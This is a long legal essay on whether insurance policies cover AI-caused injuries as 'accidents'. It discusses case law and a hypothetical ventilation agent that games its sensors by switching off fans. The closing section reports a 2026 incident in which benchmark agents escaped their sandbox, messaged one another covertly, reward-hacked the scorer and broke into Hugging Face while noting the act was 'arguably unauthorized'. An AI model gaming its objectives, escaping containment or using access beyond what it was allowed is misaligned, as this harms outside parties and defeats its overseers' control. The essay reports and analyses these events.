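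*Trim Joint District School Board of Management v Kelly* does not settle what an insurance policy means. According to a summary of the case, Lord Chancellor Haldane, who was in the majority, said that courts should read the compensation statute more generously than an insurance contract.

The victim's point of view also decides under the Warsaw Convention, an air travel treaty that made airlines liable for a passenger's injury only if an "accident" caused it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air France v. Saks* (1985), Valerie Saks had gone deaf in one ear as her flight descended to Los Angeles. All the evidence indicated that the cabin's pressure system had worked normally. The Court held that an accident must be an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, so she lost. It noted that lower courts had counted hijackings and terrorist attacks as accidents under the treaty, though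 such acts are deliberate, and passengers do not expect them.

*Saks* is awkward for people hurt by machines that don't break down. The ventilation agent also ran as usual on the day it poisoned the worker, because it stopped the fans in every cycle. A court that borrowed the *Saks* test would have to decide whether "usual" means usual for this machine or usual for ventilation. The second reading is more natural. Air passengers know that cabin pressure changes, but office workers do not know that the fans are off most of the time. (The borrowing would be loose in any case, since the treaty uses "accident" for passengers and "occurrence" for baggage and gives the two words different meanings.)

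### The policyholder's side

Workers' compensation and the Warsaw Convention exist to compensate the injured person. A liability policy is a contract between an insurer and a policyholder, and courts interpret it in light of what both parties expected. The same event can therefore be an accident for one defendant but not for another.

Two older Hawaii cases show how much depends on what the policyholder knew. Justice Eddins (2024) reviews both for the state's Supreme Court in *Aloha Petroleum, Ltd. vs. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA*. In *Caraang* (1993), a passenger fired from a moving car and killed a man. The court held that the death was an accident for the driver, who had not known the shooting was happening, but not for the passenger. The car's insurer had to defend only the driver. In *Brooks* (1984), the driver of a pick-up truck saw a passenger raping a woman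 in the back and did nothing. He said he had neither intended nor expected it, but the court refused him cover.

A developer could move from the first driver's position to the second's even if its agent's software and behavior stayed the same. Suppose nobody at the company knows at first that the fans stop. Later, an engineer sees carbon dioxide rise every afternoon in the same basement, reads complaints of people fainting there, and leaves the agent running. The company would then find it much harder to call the next injury an accident.

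### Ledesma and the employee's deliberate act

The Supreme Court of California gave the fullest answer on deliberate acts by people other than the insured in *Liberty Surplus Insurance Corporation v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Company* (2018). Ledesma & Meyer, which managed a building project at a middle school, hired Darold Hecht as an assistant superintendent in 2003 and assigned him to the site. In 2010 a 13-year-old student sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the company had been negligent in hiring, retaining and supervising him. The company's insurer, Liberty, paid for its defence but reserved the right to deny cover, and asked a federal court to declare that it owed nothing.

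The federal trial judge sided with Liberty. He thought the hiring and supervision were too remote from the abuse because they only created the potential for it. He also thought that a deliberate decision to hire someone does not become an accident just because the employer did not want anyone hurt. The company appealed, and the appeals court asked California's Supreme Court what state law was.

The Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge on both points. In California tort law, conduct causes an injury if it is a substantial factor in bringing it about, and careless hiring can be a substantial factor in an employee's abuse. A connection close enough to make the employer liable is also close enough for a policy that insures that liability. Although the hiring was deliberate, the court relied on an earlier rule that a deliberate act can lead to an accident if an "additional, unexpected,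 independent, and unforeseen happening" produces the damage. Hecht's abuse could be such a happening from the company's point of view.

Hecht himself had no cover, because a California statute bars insurance for a person's own wilful acts. The court would not extend that bar to a merely negligent employer. It accepted that society wants employers to guard against abuse, but thought the threat of being sued deters negligence even when employers are insured. It also saw no good reason to deny an abused child compensation from insurance the negligent party had bought. Cozen O'Connor's *California Holds Negligent Hiring, Retention, and Supervision Can State a Covered "Occurrence"* notes that the decision upset lower-court rulings that had found no accident because the abuser's deliberate act was the immediate cause.

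The court decided only that the claim might be covered. That is enough for the duty to defend, which requires the insurer to pay for a lawyer. In California, a policyholder has to show that a claim *may* fall within the policy, and the insurer avoids this duty only by proving that it cannot. The duty to indemnify, which requires the insurer to pay the judgment or settlement, depends on what the facts turn out to be.

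Justice Liu agreed with the result but objected to the court's statement that "accident" refers to the policyholder's conduct. The company hired Hecht on purpose, so the hiring was not an accident. In Liu's view, the accident was the abuse and the injury, which were unexpected consequences of the hiring. His reading suits harms from learned objectives better, because a developer does almost everything deliberately, and hardly any injury from software would count as an accident if the conduct itself had to be accidental.

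Courts elsewhere have had the same trouble. Barnes & Thornburg's *When Should an Accident Be an Accident* describes an Indiana case in which a young man named Toby pushed a young woman, who fell and drowned. He admitted that he meant to push her but denied that he meant her any harm, so the event was an accident if judged by the drowning but not if judged by the push. The Indiana Supreme Court called the policy's meaning "unclear" on those facts. Such a finding tends to help policyholders, because courts usually read unclear insurance wording against the insurer that drafted it.

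### Is an agent like an employee?

*Ledesma* is encouraging for a developer. Hecht was an adult who knew what he was doing, but his abuse could still be an accident from his employer's point of view. An AI agent's purposeful behaviour should be no greater obstacle to cover, and may be a smaller one, because an agent is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wilful act that the law refuses to insure. The worker's allegations would also resemble those in *Ledesma*, since careless training, testing and monitoring are the developer's own wrongs, just as careless hiring and supervision were Ledesma & Meyer's.

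But Hecht had his own history and wishes before Ledesma & Meyer hired him, which makes it easy to call his crime "independent" of the company, whereas the ventilation agent's habit came from the developer's own scoring rule and training. The insurer could argue that nothing additional happened, because the software ran as the developer had trained it and the air went bad as it normally would in a sealed room. Insurers have raised a related argument against Meta over the design of its social media platforms.

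That argument has some support in *Merced Mutual v. Mendez* (1989), the Californian case from which the "additional happening" rule comes. A man accused of sexual assault said he had mistakenly believed that the woman consented. The court refused him cover because everything had happened exactly as he intended. The developer can distinguish its case because it never intended the fans to stop. The *Merced* court also said that an accident exists when "any aspect" of the chain of events was unintended by the policyholder and happened by chance. The habit of turning the fans off fits that description well, since nobody wanted it and it arose partly by chance in training.

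Product cases may be a better guide than employment cases here. In *Geddes* (1959), which the *Ledesma* court discusses, a supplier was covered when its aluminium doors failed unexpectedly after installation. In *Hogan* (1970), a manufacturer sold a saw that cut timber to the wrong size. The policy covered the timber the saw had cut too narrow, but not the timber the customer deliberately cut wide to compensate. The saw is the closer parallel to the AI agent because it did damage without breaking down. Both cases suggest that a company can be covered for harm from a product it deliberately made or sold.

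On balance, the developer should have cover if the worker's injury came from a habit the developer did not expect. Its case is weaker if the harm came from a feature it specified and wanted, because it then cannot point to an unexpected step.

### What does "expected" mean?

Even courts that adopt the policyholder's point of view disagree about whether to ask what the policyholder actually believed or what it should have known.

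*Aloha Petroleum* is a strong statement of the first view. Honolulu and Maui had sued fossil fuel companies, including Aloha, alleging that the industry had known since the 1960s that its products would cause catastrophic climate change and had misled the public about it. Aloha wanted its insurers to pay for its defence. The insurers argued that climate damage was the foreseeable result of Aloha's deliberate acts and therefore not an accident.

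Eddins rejected that argument. A reckless company knows of a risk and takes it anyway, but knowing of a risk is different from knowing that harm is certain, and insurance exists to cover risk. His example was a taxi driver who runs a red light while texting and hits a pedestrian. The driver is reckless, but people would still call the collision a traffic accident. Under the Hawaii test, an injury is expected only if the policyholder thought it practically certain. Ginoza (2024), concurring in *Aloha Petroleum*, quotes the underlying rule, which depends on the policyholder's "subjective mental state" and does not exclude harm that the policyholder merely should have anticipated.

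Virginia's highest court had reached the opposite result in *AES v. Steadfast* (2012), on very similar facts. An Alaskan village had sued an energy company over damage from global warming, and the court ruled that the company's insurer did not have to defend the company. The court thought the damage was the "natural or probable consequence" of emissions the company had released deliberately. It did not matter whether the company had foreseen the damage.

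Under the Virginia approach, an accident has to be unforeseeable. But negligence requires foreseeable harm, so a claimant who proves negligence also proves that there was no accident, and the policy doesn't cover the claims businesses buy it for. Eddins takes this point from a concurring judge in the Virginia case, and I think it is unanswerable against a test based on foreseeability alone. An objective test can work only if it requires something stronger, such as a high probability of injury.

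The ventilation developer's test records could affect its coverage differently under each approach. In the original example, its engineers had seen the agent game the sensors in other ways. In Hawaii, that shows recklessness at most, so the developer is still covered. In Virginia, the insurer could argue that bad air was the natural result of releasing an agent known to cheat its sensors. The worker would use the same records to prove that her injury was foreseeable, which might help the insurer avoid paying her.

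Suppose a tester had measured dangerous air in the fifth minute and told her managers. Under an objective test, that measurement would probably end the cover, whatever the managers thought of it. In Hawaii, the wording of their emails would matter. "Someone in that room is going to get hurt" is good evidence that they thought injury practically certain, while "this could be a problem in some buildings" is evidence that they knew of a risk. A claimant's lawyer therefore has to be careful, because proving that the managers knew the worker would be poisoned may win a larger award but leave the company without insurance to pay it.

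As with intent in tort, it is harder to decide whether an injury was "expected" when an activity affects many people. If near-certainty that somebody, somewhere, will be hurt were enough, no large manufacturer could insure against product claims. A sensible court would apply tort law's limit and ask whether the developer was practically certain of harm to the people in a particular building.

Aloha won on the meaning of "accident" but lost much of what it wanted, because the court held that greenhouse gases fell within the policies' pollution exclusion. The ventilation developer's insurer might invoke the same exclusion, which lists fumes and gaseous contaminants. Hawaii courts limit it to traditional environmental pollution, which probably doesn't include stale air inside an office, but some other courts read the exclusion literally.

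### How coverage lawyers see chatbot claims

Lawyers for both insurers and policyholders have begun to apply these rules to people harmed after long conversations with chatbots. Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (2025), written with insurers in mind, concerns delusions and paranoia that users allegedly develop through prolonged, intimate use. It accepts that for most AI companies such injuries would be accidents, neither expected nor intended, and mentions the extensive guardrails that the best-known chatbots are understood to have. The policy's language about repeated exposure also fits an injury that builds up over months of conversation.

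According to the article, there is more room for dispute over "wrappers", apps that other companies build on top of a language model. Some serve children or psychiatric patients, and some put user engagement first. The design and safeguards of these apps could be evidence that the company expected injury, particularly in states with an objective test. States that look at what the company actually believed may require more proof, which the insurer could struggle to get because AI companies are likely to treat their training and development records as confidential.

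A guardrail, such as a filter for conversations about self-harm, shows both that the company tried to prevent injury and that it had thought about the danger. Under Hawaii's test, this does not threaten coverage, because a company that installs a filter presumably believes it will prevent at least some of the harm. But if the test is only whether the harm was foreseeable, an insurer could use the company's precautions as evidence against it.

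SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* takes the policyholder's side. It discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleging that conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot contributed to a user's suicide. The firm expects insurers to argue that such an injury results from the user's own deliberate act. It responds that the relevant standpoint is that of the insured company, which would probably neither expect nor intend the harm. It cites negligent supervision and negligent security cases, in which a third party acted deliberately and the policyholder was only careless.

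*Ledesma* is the obvious model for that answer, but it doesn't settle suicide cases, because the deliberate act in *Ledesma* was an employee's rather than the victim's. The California court said that deliberate acts by an injured claimant raise separate considerations, and it declined to revisit *Hogan*, where a customer's deliberate cutting with a saw was not covered. An insurer could rely on that. The developer would reply that the customer in *Hogan* made a calculated business choice, whereas the chatbot allegedly damaged the user's ability to choose.

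Developers have a strong interest in the outcome because other policies may not cover the harm. SDV Law warns that technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from faulty software or services, generally excludes bodily injury. A general liability insurer might also deny that a purely psychological illness is a "bodily injury", and courts disagree on whether it is. Even so, an allegation of negligent design may be enough to make that insurer pay for the defence, provided the policy has none of the AI exclusions that insurers have begun to add.

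## Does a deliberate design choice rule out insurance cover?

Even if a developer's policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer may refuse to pay for the developer's legal defense on the ground that designing software is a deliberate act, not an accident. Meta's insurers won with that argument in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026). The case is about social media, but the reasoning could apply to almost any company whose product hurts people while working roughly as designed.

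### The suits against Meta

Families have filed about 3,400 complaints alleging that Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram, caused addiction, depression and self-harm in children. School districts and local governments have filed about 1,700 more, and 43 states have also sued, to recover what they spent on the resulting mental health crisis. The plaintiffs generally allege that Meta designed the platforms to maximise engagement by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and that it deliberately targeted minors.

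Meta asked its general liability insurers to pay for its defence. They refused most claims but defended some of the families' suits under a reservation of rights, which lets an insurer pay now and dispute cover later. In November 2024 Hartford sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, for a declaration that it owed no defence. Chubb made similar claims, and at least 17 other insurers became parties. All parties agreed that California law governed the meaning of "accident".

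On 27 February 2026 Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled for the insurers. They had to meet a high standard, because California law requires an insurer to defend any suit that might fall within the policy. To rule for them, Rennie had to conclude that neither the thousands of complaints nor anything else the insurers knew left any possibility of an accident.

### Where the two-step test comes from

Rennie found that the complaints alleged only "strictly deliberate conduct" by Meta, so he then considered whether they also alleged an "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that might have produced the harm. If complaints allege only deliberate conduct and no such happening, there was no accident.

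The second step goes back to the California Court of Appeal's *Merced Mutual Ins. Co. v. Mendez* (1989), about the man who said he had mistakenly believed a colleague consented. She had sued him for both negligent and intentional assault, but the negligence claim did not oblige the insurer to defend him. The court also treated the dispute as one about the basic scope of cover, so he had the initial burden of proof.

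The California Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Delgado v. Interinsurance Exchange* concerned a homeowner, Craig Reid, who had hit and kicked 17-year-old Jonathan Delgado. Delgado dropped his claim for intentional assault, and the two agreed that Reid had negligently believed he was defending himself. Reid transferred his rights against his insurer to Delgado, who tried to collect. The court held that "accident" refers to the policyholder's conduct, and that a mistaken reason for hitting someone does not make the blows accidental. There is no accident when the policyholder intended the acts, the manner of doing them and "the objective accomplished".

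Reid and the man in *Merced* did what they intended to do to their victims. The rule is harder to apply to a company's deliberate decisions, which are usually further removed from the injury. In *Navigators v. Moorefield* (2016), a contractor knew that moisture might damage a new floor, underestimated the risk and laid it anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed with the insurer that the floor's failure was not an accident, according to EJCDC, which publishes standard engineering contracts.

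In *AIU Insurance Company v. McKesson Corporation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit turned this case law into the two questions that Rennie used. The suits against McKesson, a prescription drug distributor, alleged that it had flooded the market with opioids, concealed facts and ignored risks. McKesson pointed out that the complaints included negligence claims and referred to things it "should have known". The judges replied that negligence claimants use those words to show that a harm was foreseeable, and that the words did not amount to an allegation that McKesson had shipped the drugs inadvertently.

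McKesson also blamed the doctors, pharmacists and drug users who came between its deliveries and the deaths. The Ninth Circuit thought their behaviour, as the complaints described it, was "functionally inevitable and entirely foreseeable". It refused to apply *Ledesma*, the case about the construction company whose employee allegedly abused a student, because the California Supreme Court had confined that decision to negligent hiring, retention and supervision.

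*McKesson* is unpublished and not a precedent. But Simpson Thacher's *California Court Rules That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend Opioid Suits* (2024) reports that a federal trial court followed it later in 2024 for other McKesson policies. The ruling also depends on California law. Courts applying Kentucky and South Carolina law had ordered insurers to defend opioid manufacturers, because in those states a deliberate act can be an accident if the injury was unintentional. The consumer group United Policyholders told the Ninth Circuit that its ruling departed from every other American decision on opioid distributors, according to Mealey's *Amicus Curiae Argues In Support Of Drug Distributor In Opioid Coverage Dispute* (2024).

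### Why the negligence claims did not help Meta

Each group of plaintiffs had accused Meta of some form of negligence, and Meta argued that this obliged its insurers to defend it. Rennie answered that courts look at the facts alleged and ignore the labels. The insurers relied on the California Court of Appeal's *Quan v. Truck Ins. Exchange* (1998), which holds that "negligent" and "accidental" are not synonyms. Meta accepted that the plaintiffs alleged design choices aimed at maximising engagement. Rennie considered these voluntary business decisions, however carelessly Meta had made them.

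Three court cases give only minor examples of inadvertent conduct. Simpson Thacher's *California Court Rules That Liability Insurer Has No Duty To Defend* (2025) describes a ruling in favor of the insurer of SureFire, whose gun accessories a school shooter had used. The judge noted that nobody had alleged a mistake in SureFire's advertising, such as a misprint. In the other two cases, landowners had trees cut on property they wrongly thought was theirs. The cutting was deliberate, so there was no accident, but there might have been one if a worker had dropped a chainsaw.

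Rennie admitted an "inherent tension" in the Californian cases. Courts call a policyholder's subjective intent irrelevant, but they also examine the policyholder's purpose. He reconciled the two by treating purpose as a company's "undeniable, high-level motive", such as selling guns, cutting trees or, in Meta's case, seeking engagement.

He also rejected the claims that Meta had failed to warn users, because he saw them as misrepresentation claims tied to the design. But he said in a footnote that a failure to warn might be a separate basis for negligence, and that Meta had not argued the point separately, as another company's lawyers presumably will.

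At the second step, Meta argued that it had not anticipated eating disorders or suicidal behaviour, and that other people had created the harmful posts. Rennie compared the first argument to that of a man who deliberately struck someone in the groin and was surprised by the injury. He thought the complaints adequately alleged that children's addiction to platforms built to hold their attention was no "mere fortuity". On the second argument, he reasoned that the platforms existed to deliver other people's content, so the creation and consumption of that content were the intended result of the design.

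### Defence costs and the March verdict

Rennie ruled only on the duty to defend. He compared the complaints with the policies and made no finding about what Meta had actually intended. The insurers accepted that deciding indemnity might require evidence.

A month later, on 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in the first of the trials. It held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars, according to *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (Salimbene and Fliegel, 2026). Meta told Rennie that the verdict showed a reasonable jury could regard its conduct as accidental.

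The judge denied Meta's request in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He explained that the duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what the insurers knew, or could have known, when Meta first asked for cover, so the trial testimony came too late to be considered. He added that a company can be liable for negligence even if there was no accident in the insurance sense.

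Leaving indemnity undecided may help Meta less than it seems to. The California Supreme Court reasoned in *Delgado* that the duty to defend is broader than the duty to indemnify, so an insurer with no duty to defend had no duty to indemnify either. Meta's insurers will surely cite *Delgado* if Meta asks them to pay the jury's award. Meta could answer that the jury heard evidence, whereas Rennie had considered only allegations.

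Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling*, 2026), and no decision had appeared by early December. SureFire has also appealed, to the Ninth Circuit (Bloomberg Law, *Gun Company Appeals Ruling for Insurer in School Shooting Case*). Google has a similar dispute over its cover and won the right to have it heard in California rather than before Rennie (Law360, *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*). A Californian judge will not have to follow a Delaware trial court's reading of Californian law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes the Meta ruling as only "one court's view".

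Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, reports that several parts of the insurance industry are working out whether a claim about addictive design can ever involve an insurable accident.

### Most careless acts are deliberate acts

The main criticism of the two-step test is that it would remove cover for most negligence. For example, a builder who picks a beam that is slightly too thin has still picked it deliberately. Malone and O'Neill (2026), who represent policyholders, object in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* that an insurer could describe any side effect of a successful product as the foreseeable outcome of a deliberate business plan. United Policyholders' first *McKesson* brief, *AIU Insurance Company, et al v. McKesson Corporation, et al* (2022), traces insurance back to cargo ships, which merchants sent to sea deliberately, to show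 that insurance has always been meant to cover the risks of deliberate business.

The criticism is strongest when the two steps are read together. A defendant passes the test if its conduct was inadvertent or the harm was unforeseeable. But a negligence claimant has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, so a negligent defendant can pass only if its conduct was inadvertent. The policy would then cover the dropped chainsaw but not the thin beam. California's test leads to the same problem as Virginia's approach to "accident", though less directly.

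Such a test would make the expected-or-intended exclusion largely redundant. Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a related point about *SureFire* in Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability*. He said that foreseeability is an easier standard for insurers to meet than the one courts generally use to decide whether a policyholder expected or intended harm. Bryce Friedman, who represents insurers, replied in the same article that marketing a product in a way "you know is going to hurt people" is no accident. He is right about companies that know, but the test as Rennie applied it also applies to companies that merely should have known.

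*Merced* itself suggests a narrower reading. The court gave the example of a driver who deliberately speeds and negligently hits another car. The driver did not intend the collision, which was the act directly responsible for the injury, so it was an accident even though anyone could have foreseen that speeding might cause one. *McKesson* can also be read narrowly, since "functionally inevitable" is a much stronger phrase than "foreseeable". On these readings, insurers would still not have to cover a company that saturates a market with something it knows to be addictive, but the builder would keep his cover. Rennie's opinion goes further than it needed to, because he read "should have known" as describing deliberate conduct that carries a foreseeable risk, which is present in nearly every negligence case.

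### The ventilation agent at each step

The developer of the ventilation agent deliberately wrote its scoring rule, trained it and sold it. Whether the developer passes the first step depends a good deal on how the poisoned worker's lawyer drafts the complaint.

If the lawyer writes that the developer chose to leave out a minimum airflow to save $1,000 a year, the complaint describes a business decision and fails the first step. If the lawyer writes that an engineer meant the sensors to take a reading every minute but typed ten by mistake, the complaint describes something very like a misprint. More realistically, the lawyer would allege that nobody thought to check the air between readings. A court could reasonably call that inadvertent, because an oversight isn't a decision. The judges in *McKesson* rejected a similar argument about poor staff training, but the complaints there alleged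 that the company knew what was happening.

The worker wants a defendant with insurance, so her lawyer has a reason to plead the oversight. A state suing to punish the developer might prefer to plead the business decision. The developer can't repair a damaging complaint by winning the factual argument at trial, as Meta found, but it can send its test records to the insurer with its first request for a defence, because facts the insurer knows at that point count. Those records would show that nobody had seen the fans stop, but they would also show the agent's earlier tricks.

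At the second step, the developer would point to the habit itself as the additional happening. The insurer would object that the habit was not "independent" of the developer, but no outsider made the aluminium doors in *Geddes* fail either, and their supplier was covered. (Meta cited *Geddes*. Rennie mentions the case only when he sets out Meta's arguments.)

It is harder to show that the harm was "unforeseen". The engineers knew that the agent gamed its sensors, underestimated the danger and went ahead, much as the contractor in *Navigators* did with the damp floor. The developer would answer that the contractor knew about the dampness that ruined the floor, whereas the engineers knew only that some trick was possible. The result again depends on how specifically a court describes the risk.

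The example of the speeding driver gives the developer a better argument. The developer meant to train the agent with a crude score, as the driver meant to speed, but it did not intend the fans to stop in an occupied building, just as the driver did not intend the collision. On that reading, the insurer should pay for its defence. This seems the fairer result, because companies buy insurance for risks like a 1 in 500 yearly chance of injury in a building.

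The insurer's position would improve if many people were hurt, though scale is weaker evidence against chance for software than it was in *McKesson*. The scale of the alleged conduct in that case helped persuade the judges, because it made it hard to believe that the deaths were a matter of chance. But if the agent poisons fifty people in 1,000 buildings, all fifty injuries may follow from one training run that had a nine in ten chance of turning out harmless. A large number of victims shows that every copy had the habit, but not that the developer could have been confident the habit would develop.

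### Engagement compared with a misaligned objective

Meta's recommender, the software that picks posts for each user, allegedly did what Meta wanted, which was to get children to spend more time on its platforms. The plaintiffs say that the extra time made the children ill. In the language of *Delgado*, the objective accomplished was the one intended. By contrast, the ventilation developer wanted clean air at low cost, and the worker was poisoned because the developer achieved the low cost but not the clean air.

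One test is whether the company would have objected to the system's behaviour if it had seen a full record of it the day before anyone got hurt. Meta's managers, if the complaints are right, would have been pleased to see rising hours of use. The ventilation engineers would have seen the fans standing still for six minutes in every ten and switched the agent off. A court that accepts this distinction can follow the Meta ruling and still find an accident when an agent pursues something its developer did not want.

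The distinction is weaker if a court describes the purpose as broadly as Rennie did. The ventilation developer's broad purpose was undeniably to sell software that cuts energy bills, and switching off the fans cut them. An insurer could argue that the agent achieved that purpose and that bad air was a side effect, as depression allegedly was for Meta. The developer would have to persuade the court that clean air was also part of the purpose. The scoring rule helps because it penalised bad readings. A developer whose score rewarded only low energy use would have much less evidence.

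Recommenders also learn things that nobody chose. Suppose a company trains one to maximise viewing time, on the theory that people watch what they enjoy, and it learns that posts about extreme dieting keep anxious teenagers watching. No engineer selected those posts for those users. Viewing time was a proxy for enjoyment, as the sensor readings were for clean air, and both systems raised the number without providing what it was meant to measure. If the agent's trick is an unforeseen happening, what the recommender learned might be one too. Meta argued that the users who wrote the posts were the intervening cause. The opinion records no argument that the algorithm's learning was, so Rennie did not rule on that question.

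The distinction also no longer applies if an engineer sees the fan log and the developer keeps the agent running because customers like their lower bills. The habit is then a deliberate design choice, and the insurer can rely on everything Rennie wrote about Meta.

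## How would the 2026 Hugging Face break-in be classed?

By the summer of 2026, some OpenAI staff had noticed AI agents getting round their restrictions, and the training and testing continued. This put OpenAI in roughly the position of a developer that has seen part of the fan log. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The classifications below apply existing legal tests to facts that OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside investigators and the state of California have published. No court has made these classifications. California sued over the break-in less than three weeks ago, so nobody has tested its allegations at trial. No insurance dispute over the break-in seems to have become public.

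### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. An agent passes a task by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in an isolated environment, or sandbox, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

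Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from that group. The agents exploited flaws in a shared software service to reach the internet, then used other people's exposed login details and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

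The best evidence of what the agents were trying to do comes from the independent evaluator METR. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

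METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring software worked, so the motive was apparently not theft. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. The scorer never made that check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

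METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. "This is arguably unauthorized," one wrote in its reasoning before carrying on. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts, and said these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI, but not METR, studied how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI had wanted a persistent model, but not one that persisted in cheating. In a training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating became more common and the training reinforced it.

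The known harm was fairly modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the company's public models. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also misused a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and someone's account on another service. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes this and similar incidents as causing no reported damage, but the clean-up must have cost Hugging Face money.

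### What OpenAI had already seen

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own chronology. In late May, an internal team saw agents posting messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that it could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared software service. Investigators found the next day that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed that route, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

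OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack to happen.

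The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release accompanying the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

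Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that he is asking for the return of money that people and organisations lost, and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be

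80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements customer by customer. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to it than the penalties.

### Does OpenAI's reply help it?

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously, and pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

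The reply helps somewhat on whether OpenAI was careless, because testing models with safeguards off looks less reckless if every competent laboratory does it. But American courts treat common practice only as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

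OpenAI's reply probably weakens the case that the break-in was unexpected, because it is hard to be surprised by a problem that every competitor has identified. In July, however, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that this was "an unprecedented incident". The two statements are consistent only if the reply describes the general risk and the spokesperson was describing this particular incident. It was already well known that agents cheat on tests and sometimes get past restrictions, but a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on another company was new.

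Timing also matters, because courts ask what OpenAI knew or should have known in July. Much of the evidence that other laboratories have the same problem came later. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed around the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits filed against five AI companies, lists incidents that the press reported in September and October. They include an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police.

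Some of the evidence is earlier, though. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, cites the research paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, some of whose authors were from OpenAI. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but got credit for only 120. According to the post, it captured the other 90 through flaws it had not been told to use. This is very different from attacking another company, but it shows that agents on this benchmark tended to use methods their testers had not assigned.

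Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that foreseeability could become easier to argue as such incidents become more frequent. The same reply would therefore be more damaging in a later case.

### Intent

On the published facts, OpenAI did not intend the break-in. It wanted to measure its models' hacking skills inside a sandbox, and attacking Hugging Face did not help it do that. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

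The alternative test of intent is whether someone at OpenAI knew that a break-in was substantially certain. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, while the people handling the July outage knew that agents had taken over a shared service. Even if a court combined what they all knew, it would find that OpenAI knew of a serious risk of another escape, rather than the near-certainty of an attack on an outside company. OpenAI had also just closed the route it knew about.

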